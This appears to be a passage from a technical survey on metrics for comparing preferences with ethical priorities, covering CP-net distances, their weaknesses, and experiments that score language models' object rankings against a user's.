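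### Distance from ethical priorities

This work was meant to measure how far a person's or an AI system's preferences stray from ethical priorities. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a system with one CP-net for preferences and another for priorities. If the distance between the nets is below a threshold, the system follows the preferences. Otherwise it goes through the preference order until it finds a decision that is an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold. The abstract of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) reports that following the principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own preferences.

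A single threshold is a poor safeguard, though, because the distance doesn't reflect how serious a disagreement is. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* gives the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible, even if that means running over small animals. If a trip has ten unconditional features, a driver who departs from the priorities only on sparing animals is at distance 0.25 from them, the same as a driver who departs only on the choice of radio station. Putting the ethical features first in a shared feature order would help, because disagreements on them would then add much more to the distance.

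Symmetry is also unhelpful here, because the penalty measure penalizes a driver for preferences about radio stations even if the ethical priorities leave that choice open. A one-way count of violated priorities would avoid this.

*Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) extends the comparison to nets with constraints that rule out some combinations. More recent work on AI and human values often uses other representations. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value system as a weak order, which cannot represent incomparability. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) represents how an agent makes decisions as a list of numbers, so that a metric can compare it with human values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares language models' stated values with those they act on, scoring each of ten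 values −1, 0 or 1 and adding up the differences. It scores an absent value as 0, the same as a neutral one, so missing information is again treated as indifference.

Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) also used the penalty measure in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment*. They tested language models from 2023 as car assistants that decide which of 40 objects, such as an umbrella, matter most in each of 23 situations. They compared the language models' weak orders with a model user's, using both the penalty measure with p = 1/2 and the share of the user's strict preferences that the language model also had.

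The two measures favoured opposite methods. One method tied all objects that the model's answers linked in a cycle. With Llama 2, it put all 40 objects in a single tie in nearly every situation and matched only 1% of the user's strict preferences. Yet its penalty distance was 177, lower than any result from the two methods that drew finer distinctions (182 to 254), because a complete tie adds only half a point for each pair that the user ranks. The method that matched the most strict preferences, 85% with GPT-4, sorted the objects into more than 20 levels on average, while the user had fewer than four. The penalty distance therefore added half a point for each of the many user ties that this method broke, which the one-way share ignores.
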